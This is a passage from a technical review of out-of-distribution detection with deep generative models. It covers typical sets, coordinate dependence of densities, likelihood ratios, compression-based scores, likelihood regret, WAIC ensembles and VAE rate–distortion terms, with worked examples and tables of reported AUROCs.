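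Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for essentially any statistic that gives different inputs the same value, some OOD distribution is undetectable. They construct such a distribution by rearranging the inputs that share each value, which leaves the distribution of the statistic unchanged. For example, points drawn from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian can each be moved along a circle around the origin until they reach the diagonal. The new points all lie on a line, but their log-densities under the Gaussian have the same distribution as before. Likelihood therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 for separating the new points from the original ones, and a typicality rule based on likelihood does no better. Using several statistics together makes some of these distributions detectable, but others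 remain undetectable as long as different inputs can share the values of all the statistics.

### Densities depend on the coordinates

Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on the coordinates. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an invertible change in how an input is represented should not change whether that input is an anomaly. Density-based rules violate this principle.

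Take an exponential variable with density $p(x)=e^{-x}$ for $x>0$. A value of 0.1 has density 0.905 and a value of 5 has density 0.007, so the second looks far more suspicious. Now record each value through the variable's own distribution function, $u=1-e^{-x}$. The change-of-variables formula divides the density by the derivative $du/dx=e^{-x}$:

$$p_U(u)=\frac{e^{-x}}{e^{-x}}=1$$

Every input now has the same density, although $u$ contains exactly the same information as $x$, so neither a low-likelihood rule nor a typicality rule can flag anything. With $v=1-e^{-2x}$, the density becomes $e^{x}/2$, which reverses the original ranking of inputs by density.

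A ratio of two densities survives the change. Let the OOD data be exponential with mean 2, so that $q(x)=\tfrac12e^{-x/2}$ and $p(x)/q(x)=2e^{-x/2}$. In the new coordinate $u$, the OOD density is $\tfrac12e^{-x/2}/e^{-x}=\tfrac12e^{x/2}$, and the ratio is

$$\frac{p_U(u)}{q_U(u)}=\frac{1}{\tfrac12e^{x/2}}=2e^{-x/2}$$

as before. Both densities pick up the same factor, which cancels.

The same trick works in any number of dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh pass each coordinate through its distribution function given the earlier coordinates, which turns any strictly positive density on a convex region into a uniform one on a cube. They also show that changing a single coordinate can give every point almost any chosen density. Even if the overall distribution must stay the same, an invertible map in two or more dimensions can exchange the densities of two chosen points.

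These results apply directly to flow models because a flow's latent vector is an invertible re-description of the input. In a perfect flow, the latent density is the data's density in latent coordinates, and the log-determinant converts between it and the likelihood. Choosing between the likelihood and the latent density term therefore means choosing coordinates, and probability theory gives no reason to prefer pixels. The swapping result also implies that two perfect flows with the same Gaussian base distribution could rank the latent densities of two images in opposite orders.

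It is less clear how much the choice of coordinates matters in practice. The likelihood does well on most tabular datasets in their default coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh concede that developers rarely change coordinates to undermine a detector, but they point out that camera settings and image resizing are also arbitrary choices. Their construction does not apply directly to discrete data, because relabelling leaves probabilities unchanged, though the choice of categories plays a similar role. It follows from their argument that low density alone is not evidence of an anomaly, but experiments are needed to determine whether pixel values are a bad choice of coordinates.

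### The typical set

Another argument against flagging low likelihoods involves no change of coordinates and depends on where samples fall. For the 100-dimensional standard Gaussian of the previous section, the log-density is highest at the origin, where it equals $-50\log 2\pi=-91.9$. Samples have an average log-density of −141.9 with a standard deviation of about 7. The most likely point is therefore unlike a typical sample, with a log-density about seven standard deviations above the average.

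In a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density at distance $r$ from the origin is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, but the volume of a thin shell at that distance is proportional to $r^{99}$. Their product, which determines how many samples fall at each distance, peaks near $r=10$ and falls off quickly on both sides. Fewer than one sample in ten trillion lies within 5 units of the origin, where the density is highest.

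Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that image models behave similarly. They use the typical set, a notion from information theory. For single inputs, it contains every $x$ whose negative log-density is within $\epsilon$ of the entropy $H$:

$$\big|-\log p(x)-H\big|\le\epsilon$$

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions, the typicality condition becomes $\tfrac12\big|d-\|x-\mu\|^2/\sigma^2\big|\le\epsilon$, which describes a shell of radius $\sigma\sqrt d$ around $\mu$. An all-black image had the highest density of any input tested on a FashionMNIST model, yet the model never generated one. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gives SVHN images high likelihoods but doesn't generate anything resembling them. If such images are outside the typical set,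 a typicality rule can detect them. The rule misses OOD distributions whose typical sets lie inside the model's, and a model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, which can contain more of them.

The typical set does not determine which statistic to use, because an input can be typical by one statistic and atypical by another. Li and colleagues compare the norm of a Gaussian vector with the average of its coordinates. In 100 dimensions, the origin has a very unusual norm, but its average coordinate is 0, the expected value. A vector of 100 ones has a typical norm of 10, but its average is ten standard deviations from the expected value. Preferring the norm because it determines the density would make the choice of statistic depend on the choice of coordinates again.

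The Gaussian picture also may not carry over to images. Wang, Dai and colleagues note in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the known results about samples concentrating in this way cover special classes of distribution that do not describe most practical data. They nonetheless found the likelihood reversal even with a single Gaussian fitted to the pixels. Fitted to CIFAR-10, the Gaussian's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN under a one-sided rule and 0.76 under a typicality rule. A test for leftover correlations between the Gaussian model's pixel prediction errors reached 0.95.

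Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that defects specific to deep models cause the reversal. Their doubt seems justified, but a single Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs, so the experiment can't show that the true density of CIFAR-10 images would behave the same way.

### Whether estimation error is to blame

Zhang and colleagues argue that SVHN's images of house numbers have a high density only under the trained model, because the model is wrong. The typical-set explanation requires them to have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution. Zhang and colleagues reason that one would not expect to draw a house number from that distribution even with infinitely many samples, so house numbers should have zero density under it. Detection with a perfect model would then be trivial in any coordinates, because a density of zero remains zero when the coordinates change.

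They support this with an example of how small the error can be. Suppose the ID distribution is uniform over a million items and the OOD distribution is uniform over 10,000 others. A model that moves 1% of its probability from the ID items to the OOD items gives each ID item a probability of $0.99\times10^{-6}$ and each OOD item $10^{-6}$, so every OOD item has a higher likelihood than every ID item. Yet the average negative log-likelihood on ID data rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8256 nats. With 100 OOD items instead of 10,000, moving 0.01% is enough, and the rise is 0.0001 nats. Such a model generates convincing samples and scores well on held-out data, so nobody would notice the problem without testing it on OOD inputs.

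An experiment on real images also supports this. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST and used its likelihood to detect MNIST images, which gave an AUROC of 0.097. When they also trained the model to give MNIST images low likelihoods, the AUROC rose to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of held-out FashionMNIST images fell only from −1550 to −1562. A model can therefore fit FashionMNIST almost equally well whether or not it tends to give MNIST images higher likelihoods than FashionMNIST images.

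Their other objections to the typical-set explanation are weaker. They point out that no method can perfectly separate two distributions that overlap, but the errors may be negligible. The two 100-dimensional Gaussians with different variances in the previous section overlap everywhere, and a typicality rule still separates them almost completely.

They also object that a wrong model can detect better than the true one when the distributions overlap. To show this, they treated a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model was clearly worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but its AUROC against CelebA was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the original. This is surprising but possible, because the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the best statistic is $p/q$, and a wrong model may happen to be closer to it than $p$ is.

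A third objection is that being small and probable can't be what makes the typical set the right definition of "in-distribution". For a long series of coin flips, each with a 75% chance of heads, the typical set contains the sequences with about 75% heads and leaves out the most likely sequence, which is all heads. Replacing one of the typical sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is just as small and slightly more probable. This is a fair criticism of the definition, though a detector based on the typical set may still work well.

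The answer then depends on whether the distributions overlap, which Zhang and colleagues admit can't be tested. Le Lan and Dinh accept that CIFAR-10 and SVHN can be assumed to be disjoint, but reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise would give both a positive density everywhere. This is technically correct but barely helps their argument. If the noise is small enough, the density of CIFAR-10 at an image of a house number would be tiny, and a perfect model would still flag the image.

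For pairs like this one, estimation error must be a large part of the explanation. The entropy difference that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem identified can outweigh the KL term only because the KL term is small for the trained model. For other OOD data, the typical-set view is right. Suppose a camera that used to photograph all kinds of scenes gets stuck and sends only pictures of clear sky. These pictures belong to the training distribution and may have high densities under it, so even a perfect model would not flag them for low likelihood.

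Zhang and colleagues observe that when a model wrongly gives OOD images high likelihoods, those likelihoods are also far from the ID average, so a typicality rule catches the images. The success of typicality rules on images therefore doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Better density models can detect less

Even if estimation error is the problem, a better-fitting model does not always improve detection. Li and colleagues tested this with Gaussian mixtures fitted to ImageNet features from a trained classifier. The mixture with covariances estimated from the data had the highest likelihood on ID data. As they moved the covariances towards the identity matrix, the fit got worse, but detection of images from unfamiliar categories improved at every step. With RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, the worst-fitting models detected CIFAR-10 poorly, but beyond some point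 further gains in likelihood lowered the AUROC.

Their one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The ID data come from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and the model is $\mathcal{N}(\mu,1)$. The true value, $\mu=0$, gives an AUROC of 0.855 against OOD data from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$. Setting $\mu=-1$ raises it to 0.919, and as $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, it approaches the optimum of 0.921 while the fit becomes arbitrarily bad. The error helps because it shifts the model's mean away from the OOD data. If the OOD data came from $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$ instead, the same error would make detection much worse.

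Li and colleagues conclude that generative models answer the wrong question. What a detector needs is the probability that an input is OOD. If a proportion $\alpha$ of inputs is ID, that probability is

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x)=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,q(x)}{\alpha\,p(x)+(1-\alpha)\,q(x)}=\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

which depends on $x$ only through the Neyman–Pearson ratio. The likelihood supplies one half of it. They illustrate the mismatch with a dataset of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model that captures the frequency of each breed makes a typical dog 100 times less likely than a typical cat. That is accurate, and useless to someone who wants to detect other animals.

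These experiments are compatible with the argument of Zhang and colleagues, whose own example shows that the errors that matter for detection barely affect held-out likelihood. A model can therefore improve on ID data and get no better elsewhere. But the experiments do undermine the hope that better density models will make the likelihood reliable without further effort. Li and colleagues scored images by the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator. This loss approximates a bound on the likelihood. It failed badly at detecting pictures of textures but did reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

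### Two terms and their sum

For a known OOD distribution, the terms of a likelihood are at least as informative as their sum because of the data-processing inequality: no calculation performed on a set of statistics can make two distributions easier to tell apart. If $T$ is the pair of terms and $g(T)$ their sum, then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_T\,\|\,Q_T\big)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{g(T)}\,\|\,Q_{g(T)}\big)$$

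where the subscripts mark the distribution of the statistic for ID and OOD inputs. The same holds for the total variation distance, which is the largest gap any rule can achieve between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. The two sides of the KL inequality are equal when the density ratio of the pair depends only on the sum. In that case, the separate terms add nothing.

The guarantee covers only the best rule for a known $q$, so a rule chosen without knowing $q$ can do worse than the sum. Suppose the two terms, after centring, are independent standard Gaussians for ID inputs, and OOD inputs differ only by a shift of 1.5 up or down in each term. The second-stage density is a Gaussian fitted to both terms on ID data. The AUROCs are then as follows.

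| Shift of the two terms | Sum, flagged when low | Sum, typicality rule | Second-stage density on both terms | Best rule for this shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both down | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| both up | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| one up, one down | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

When the terms move in opposite directions, the pair can detect the change but the sum cannot. When they move together, the sum contains all the useful information, and the second-stage density does worse than a typicality rule on the sum because it also responds to harmless variation in the difference between the terms. The density's advantage is that it scores 0.84 whichever way the terms move.

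A developer cannot determine which row applies from ID data alone. Morningstar and colleagues tried to rank statistics without OOD data, using a bound on typicality, and found that several statistics had indistinguishable values. To choose between them, a developer needs either an assumption about how OOD inputs will differ from ID data or measurements on OOD data similar to what the detector will receive.

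## Comparing the likelihood with a reference value

Several detectors keep the full likelihood but compare it with a reference value. The reference may be a constant, such as the average log-likelihood of the training data, or the detector may compute one for each input, for example with a second model. If detection works with a constant, the likelihood already contained the necessary information and the problem was the one-sided rule. A reference that varies between inputs adds information, so its success may mean that the likelihood alone lacked information needed for detection.

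### The average training log-likelihood

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues takes a batch of $M$ inputs and computes

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M-\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|,\qquad \hat H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\log p(x_n^{\text{train}})$$

The test estimates the model's entropy with $\hat H$, the average negative log-likelihood of the $N$ training inputs. Estimating the entropy from images generated by the model worked less well. For a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged every batch of 25 images from NotMNIST, a set of letters in many fonts, when it used the training average, but none when it used generated images.

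To set the threshold, Nalisnick and colleagues draw 50 batches of size $M$ from held-out ID data, compute $\hat\epsilon$ for each and take the 99th percentile. They do this before deployment, so a new input requires only one likelihood evaluation. The test assumes that all the inputs in a batch come from the same source.

Batches help because averages vary less than single values. Suppose the mean OOD log-likelihood is one ID standard deviation above the ID mean. Single inputs from the two groups overlap heavily, but averages over 25 inputs vary only a fifth as much, so the same gap is five standard deviations of the average. At a false-alarm rate of 1% of batches, the test with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image SVHN batches.

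Increasing the batch size doesn't help if the OOD data have the same average likelihood as the training data. Under a Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images peaked at nearly the same value, and $\hat\epsilon$ was smaller for the CIFAR images than for held-out CelebA images. The test's detection rate also depends on the model. With models trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged 99% of two-image NotMNIST batches using a VAE, but only 1% of 25-image batches using a PixelCNN.

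Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain that the test fails in such cases because it corrects only for the entropy of the ID data. If the OOD data are simpler than the training data but the model fits them worse by about the same amount, the KL and entropy terms in their decomposition cancel. The average likelihoods then match, and the test cannot detect the OOD data.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested the typicality rule on single images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the rule detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.845, close to the 0.870 that Morningstar and colleagues later measured. For CelebA images its AUROC was 0.458, compared with 0.621 for the plain likelihood. Because 0.458 is below 0.5, CelebA images were slightly more likely than CIFAR-10's own images to have a likelihood near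 the CIFAR-10 average.

The much lower scores for Nalisnick and colleagues' test in Serrà and colleagues' comparison with other methods are listed as AUROCs but are almost certainly detection rates at a very low false-alarm rate. The scores, 0.420 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN and 0.140 on FashionMNIST to MNIST, equal the fractions of two-image batches that the test flagged, so they do not show that it is worse than guessing.

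### Subtracting a second model's log-likelihood

A reference model can correct for the entropy of the OOD data as well. Let $R$ be the reference model's distribution and $r$ its density, and score each input by $\log p_\theta(x)-\log r(x)$. For OOD inputs, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem apply their decomposition to both terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta-\log r]=-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-H(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)+H(Q)$$

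The entropy appears twice with opposite signs because both models score the same inputs. The same thing happens to $H(P)$ for ID inputs, which leaves an average ID advantage of

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

The last two terms depend on the reference. If the reference fits the OOD data much worse than the ID data, these terms can make the whole expression negative and reverse the score.

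The 100-dimensional Gaussians from earlier show how this works. The ID data follow $\mathcal N(0,I)$, the OOD data follow $\mathcal N(0,0.25\,I)$, and the model of the ID data is perfect.

| Reference distribution | Average advantage of ID inputs, in nats |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal N(0,0.25\,I)$, the true OOD distribution | +112.5 |
| $\mathcal N(0,0.5\,I)$ | +37.5 |
| $\mathcal N(0,I)$, the ID distribution itself | 0 |
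| $\mathcal N(0,4\,I)$ | −28.1 |
| none (likelihood alone) | −37.5 |

The reference corrects the reversal when it is narrower than the ID distribution, but not when it is wider. As it widens further, the advantage approaches −37.5, because a nearly flat reference is effectively Bishop's constant $p_{\text{out}}$. In this example, the likelihood only has to be compared with a baseline, because every score in the table depends solely on the input's distance from the origin. But two images with the same likelihood under the main model can have different likelihoods under the reference, so a ratio may separate images that the likelihood alone cannot.

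*Resultant* (2024) derives a simple condition for the reference to help. The ratio's average ID advantage exceeds the likelihood's by

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log r(x)]-\mathbb{E}_P[\log r(x)]$$

so the reference must itself give OOD inputs higher likelihoods than ID inputs. Nothing guarantees this. A reference that favours simple images helps on CIFAR-10 to SVHN but works against the detector when the datasets swap roles. On SVHN to CIFAR-10, where Glow's likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.990, Morningstar and colleagues found that dividing by a background model lowered it to 0.819.

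Zhang and Wischik interpret these ratios as Neyman–Pearson tests with $r$ as a proxy for the unknown OOD density. On that view, choosing a reference means guessing what OOD data will look like, even if the developer uses no OOD examples.

### Background models

A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA will encounter bacteria that were unknown when it was trained. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a sequence model on ten known classes and used its likelihood to detect classes discovered later, with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of a sequence's letters that are G or C, which varies widely among bacteria. Similarly, under a model trained on FashionMNIST, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels.

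Their remedy assumes that an input consists of a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, generated independently, so that $p(x)=p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. If a background model $p_{\theta_0}$ fits the background as well as the main model does, the background terms cancel:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}\approx\log p_\theta(x_S)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

The background model has the same architecture as the main one, but its training data contain random errors. Each pixel or DNA letter has a fixed chance, usually 10% to 20%, of changing to a different random value. This should destroy objects and meaningful DNA patterns while preserving overall statistics. A penalty on large weights can also help stop the background model from learning detail.

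The method doubles the computation needed for training and scoring, and developers must choose the error rate and the penalty. Ren and colleagues chose them using OOD data from a different source than the final test, such as greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images for the SVHN experiment. Developers with no OOD examples cannot do this, although Ren and colleagues say they can use simulated OOD data instead.

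The image experiments used PixelCNN++, which is neither a VAE nor a flow. The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for a model trained on FashionMNIST and tested against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. However, reversing the likelihood, so that higher values indicate out-of-distribution inputs, would already have given 0.911 and 0.905, so most of the improvement came from correcting the direction. The DNA result is better evidence that the ratio adds information, because the AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755 and reversing the likelihood would have lowered it.

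The method transferred poorly to flows and VAEs. Morningstar and colleagues trained a background Glow on CIFAR-10 with an error rate of 15% and got an AUROC of 0.064 on SVHN, the same as the likelihood's. The two scores also matched to within 0.001 on nearly every other OOD dataset for that model, so subtracting the background term must have barely changed the ranking of images. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) measured 0.265 on SVHN for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.193 for the likelihood. Results for VAEs on FashionMNIST to MNIST conflict. Xiao and colleagues obtained 0.924, but Morningstar and colleagues obtained 0.503 with a VAE whose likelihood scored 0.931.

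Both groups suspect the architecture. PixelCNN++ gives every pixel its own likelihood term, so comparing two models can remove the background pixel by pixel. A VAE compresses the whole image into a short code and, as Xiao and colleagues put it, smooths out the background. This explanation is plausible for VAEs, but it doesn't explain why the ratio didn't help with Glow. A poor choice of error rate might explain that, since Morningstar and colleagues used one fixed value. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, raises the more basic difficulty that a developer has to identify the background statistics and train a model of them before using the method on new data.

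### Compressed file size

Serrà and colleagues avoid training a second model by using an ordinary image compressor as the reference. Their score is

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the size of the image after lossless compression and both terms are in bits per dimension. A lossless compressor implies a probability distribution in which an image that compresses to $b$ bits has probability $2^{-b}$, so $S$ is a log-likelihood ratio with the sign reversed. A positive $S$ means that the general-purpose compressor describes the image in fewer bits than the trained model does, which makes zero a natural threshold. The score adds almost no computing cost and has no settings apart from the choice of compressor.

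The idea came from a close relationship between likelihood and file size. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size ranged from −0.90 to −0.96, depending on the model and compressor. When Serrà and colleagues simplified images of random noise by averaging the pixels over larger and larger blocks, the likelihood rose at every step. File size alone detected SVHN images about as poorly as the likelihood of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.077 compared with 0.083, even though the compressor was not trained on CIFAR-10.

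The difference between the two is the part of the likelihood that file size doesn't explain, and it is informative. With the compressor FLIF, it reached an AUROC of 0.950 on SVHN. Reversing the likelihood would already give 0.917, so here too the correction mostly fixes the direction. On traffic signs, $S$ reached 0.931, compared with 0.609 for Glow's likelihood and 0.689 for the likelihood's distance from its average. This larger gap suggests that file size supplied information that the likelihood lacked.

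Serrà and colleagues took their ID scores from training images, which a model may fit better than new images from the same source, and this inflates their results. When they treated the CIFAR-10 test set as if it were OOD, $S$ had an AUROC of 0.618 instead of the ideal 0.5. Its AUROC of 0.736 on CIFAR-100 therefore overstates how well it detects OOD images.

The choice of compressor matters more than the paper's summary suggests:

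| Compressor | CIFAR-10 to SVHN | FashionMNIST to MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| PNG | 0.787 | 0.841 |
| JPEG2000 | 0.974 | 0.493 |
| FLIF | 0.950 | 0.997 |

All these AUROCs are for Glow. JPEG2000 is the best reference for one pair and useless for the other, and a developer without OOD data could not have known which pair it would work for. Serrà and colleagues also report that larger Glow models improved detection of SVHN with PNG from 0.765 to 0.950, but 0.950 is their FLIF result. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 0.787 for the largest model with PNG, so most of the apparent benefit of size probably comes from confusing the two compressors.

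Xiao and colleagues tested the correction on a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. With PNG, it detected SVHN well, at 0.912, but scored 0.032 on random noise, which the likelihood alone detected perfectly. This happened because the VAE's likelihoods vary much less between datasets than a flow's. The VAE averaged 4.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 5.98 on noise, while Glow averaged 4.05 and 9.38. Noise hardly compresses, so subtracting its file size more than cancels the VAE's small gap between noise and CIFAR-10.

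However, the VAE's figure for noise is suspicious, because no properly normalised model can average fewer than 8 bits per value on independent, uniformly random 8-bit values, whose entropy is 8 bits. Either the noise was less random than Xiao and colleagues describe or their estimate was wrong. The failure may therefore not be general, though they say that flows sometimes show it too. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applied the correction to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and reported results comparable to those of the best generative detectors.

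### Refitting the encoder to one input

Xiao and colleagues proposed a reference designed for VAEs. They keep the trained decoder fixed and adjust the encoder to maximise the ELBO of the single input under test. The likelihood regret is the improvement:

$$\text{regret}(x)=\mathrm{ELBO}(x;\text{refitted encoder})-\mathrm{ELBO}(x;\text{trained encoder})$$

An encoder should already handle inputs similar to its training data well, so refitting it to them should help little. Refitting can help more with OOD inputs because the encoder wasn't trained on them.

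The name suggests a comparison of two likelihoods, and Xiao and colleagues describe it that way. But a VAE's likelihood depends only on its prior and decoder, and refitting the encoder changes neither. As the ELBO equals $\log p(x)$ minus the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior, $\log p(x)$ cancels:

$$\text{regret}(x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\text{trained}}(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\text{refitted}}(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

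Regret therefore measures the trained encoder's avoidable error on an input. In practice, Xiao and colleagues compute the difference with the tighter importance-weighted bound instead of the ELBO, but the true log-likelihood still cancels. The success of regret thus shows that the looseness of the bound is a useful statistic in its own right, but it is not evidence for or against the likelihood being informative.

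For a model trained on FashionMNIST and tested against MNIST, regret had an AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.201 for the likelihood. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, regret scored 0.875 and the likelihood 0.193. With the same CIFAR-10 model, regret scored 0.714 on CelebA and 0.691 on LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, where the likelihood was close to chance. These are modest results, but the best among the methods Xiao and colleagues compared. The PNG correction beat regret on SVHN, but its failure on noise was more severe than any of regret's failures.

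The method relies on the short latent code to limit how much refitting can raise an image's likelihood. When Xiao and colleagues refitted the decoder as well, the VAE could adapt to almost any image, and the AUROC fell to 0.124 on MNIST and 0.195 on SVHN. Even with the decoder fixed, a very large VAE that had overfitted its training data did slightly worse, because refitting then also raised the likelihood of held-out ID images. Refitting takes up to about 0.3 seconds per image, roughly as long as their ordinary likelihood estimate. This is fast enough for occasional checks but slow for a system that processes a stream of images.

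### Disagreement between models

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, compared the likelihood with its own variation across several models. They train five models with different random starting values and score an input by

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

where the mean and variance run over the models. A low score counts as OOD. The formula comes from the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, which calls for parameters sampled from a Bayesian posterior, and the separately trained models are a substitute for such samples. The method assumes that the models agree about ID inputs, which they all trained on, and disagree about others. It multiplies the cost of training and scoring by five.

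In the original experiments, which used Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, WAIC raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.075 to 1.000 and on CelebA from 0.756 to 0.997. These results puzzled Choi and colleagues. When they fitted ensembles of Gaussians to Gaussian data, WAIC was highest at the centre and fell steadily with distance, just like the likelihood, so it should have failed on inputs whose likelihood is too high.

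Other groups did not reproduce the SVHN result. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glows and found that the WAIC scores of SVHN images overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 images or exceeded them. Neither the original optimiser nor the original stopping rule changed this. Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.143 with their own five Glows. With FashionMNIST as the training set and MNIST as the out-of-distribution set, Ren and colleagues got 0.221 using PixelCNN++ models, whereas Choi and colleagues got 0.766 using VAEs.

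A rough calculation shows why the results might depend so much on training. SVHN images have log-likelihoods about 2,300 nats higher than CIFAR-10 images under a typical Glow. To cancel this difference, the variance in log-likelihood between models must be about 2,300 higher for SVHN, which requires a standard deviation of at least 48 nats. That is less than 1% of an SVHN image's log-likelihood, or about 0.02 bits per dimension. Ensembles whose models vary slightly more or less than this can give opposite results, though nobody has shown that this explains why the original experiment and the later ones differed.

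WAIC also combines two very different kinds of evidence. Averaging the likelihoods of several Glows barely helps, so any real improvement must come from the variance, which a single model's likelihood cannot supply. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, dropped the mean and scored disagreement alone. For $M$ models they compute

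$$D(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_{m}w_m^2},\qquad w_m=\frac{p(x|\theta_m)}{\sum_{j}p(x|\theta_j)}$$

The score $D$ is $M$ when all the models give the input the same likelihood, and it approaches 1 when one model's likelihood is much larger than the rest. Multiplying every model's likelihood for an input by the same factor leaves $D$ unchanged, so the general level of the likelihood, including the effect of entropy, doesn't affect the score. They reported that the score clearly outperformed earlier detectors on common benchmarks.

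This score is even more sensitive to small differences than WAIC. If one of five models assigns an image a log-likelihood 3 nats above the others, $D$ falls from 5 to 1.4, even though the log-likelihood may be several thousand nats. The models therefore have to agree very closely on ID images, or the score will already be too low there to fall much further on OOD images. In one version of their method, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato train a single encoder and sample only the decoder's parameters, so that differences between encoders can't cause disagreement.

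## Rate, distortion and posterior entropy in variational autoencoders

A VAE's ELBO is minus the sum of rate and distortion. The detectors in the previous section compare that sum, or a tighter estimate of the likelihood, with a reference value. A simpler option is to use the two terms separately. They measure different ways in which an image can be unusual, and on some OOD data one rises while the other falls.

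### What each term responds to

The rate has two parts of its own, because a KL divergence is a cross-entropy minus an entropy:

$$\text{rate}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[-\log p(z)\big]}_{\text{cross-entropy with the prior}}-\underbrace{H\big(q(z|x)\big)}_{\text{posterior entropy}}$$

With a Gaussian encoder, a standard Gaussian prior and $m$ latent dimensions, the parts are

$$\text{cross-entropy}=\frac{\|\mu\|^2+\|\sigma\|^2}{2}+\frac m2\log 2\pi,\qquad \text{entropy}=\sum_j\log\sigma_j+\frac m2\log 2\pi e$$

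A code far from the origin raises the cross-entropy, and a narrow encoder distribution lowers the entropy. The two one-dimensional inputs in the first section have similar rates, 2 and 1.8 nats, but cross-entropies of 3.42 and 0.92.

A linear VAE illustrates the difference between rate and distortion. Its decoder has mean $Wz$ and noise of variance $s^2$ on every pixel. The part of an image in the subspace spanned by the columns of $W$ determines the code, and therefore the rate. The decoder cannot reproduce the rest, which adds its squared length divided by $2s^2$ to the distortion. Unusual amounts of features the model has learned therefore affect the rate, while features it has not learned add to the distortion.

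In this linear model the true posterior has covariance $(I+W^\top W/s^2)^{-1}$, which does not depend on the image, so the posterior entropy cannot help detect out-of-distribution images. It can help in a real VAE, because the decoder is nonlinear and the posterior is narrower where a small change in the code would change the reconstruction a lot.

An out-of-distribution input can raise or lower any of these terms. A washed-out photograph has weaker features, so its code lies nearer the origin and its reconstruction error is smaller. A detector that flags only high values would rate it as safer than a normal photograph. A normal rate alone is also weak evidence that an image is in-distribution, because an encoder that shrinks images to short codes can give very different images the same code.

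### How the terms cancel

Suppose rate and distortion are independent and normally distributed, with the means and standard deviations below. High rates, high distortions and low ELBOs count as suspicious.

| Statistic | ID images | OOD images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 20 ± 2 | 30 ± 2 | 0.9998 |
| Distortion | 80 ± 4 | 70 ± 4 | 0.04 |
| ELBO | −100 ± 4.5 | −100 ± 4.5 | 0.5 |

The OOD images have codes that are improbable under the prior, but the decoder reproduces the images unusually well. The rate separates the two groups almost perfectly. The distortion also separates them well, but it is lower for the OOD images, so reversing the score would give 0.96. The ELBO has exactly the same distribution in both groups, so a typicality rule fails as badly as a one-sided rule, and averaging the ELBO over a batch wouldn't help.

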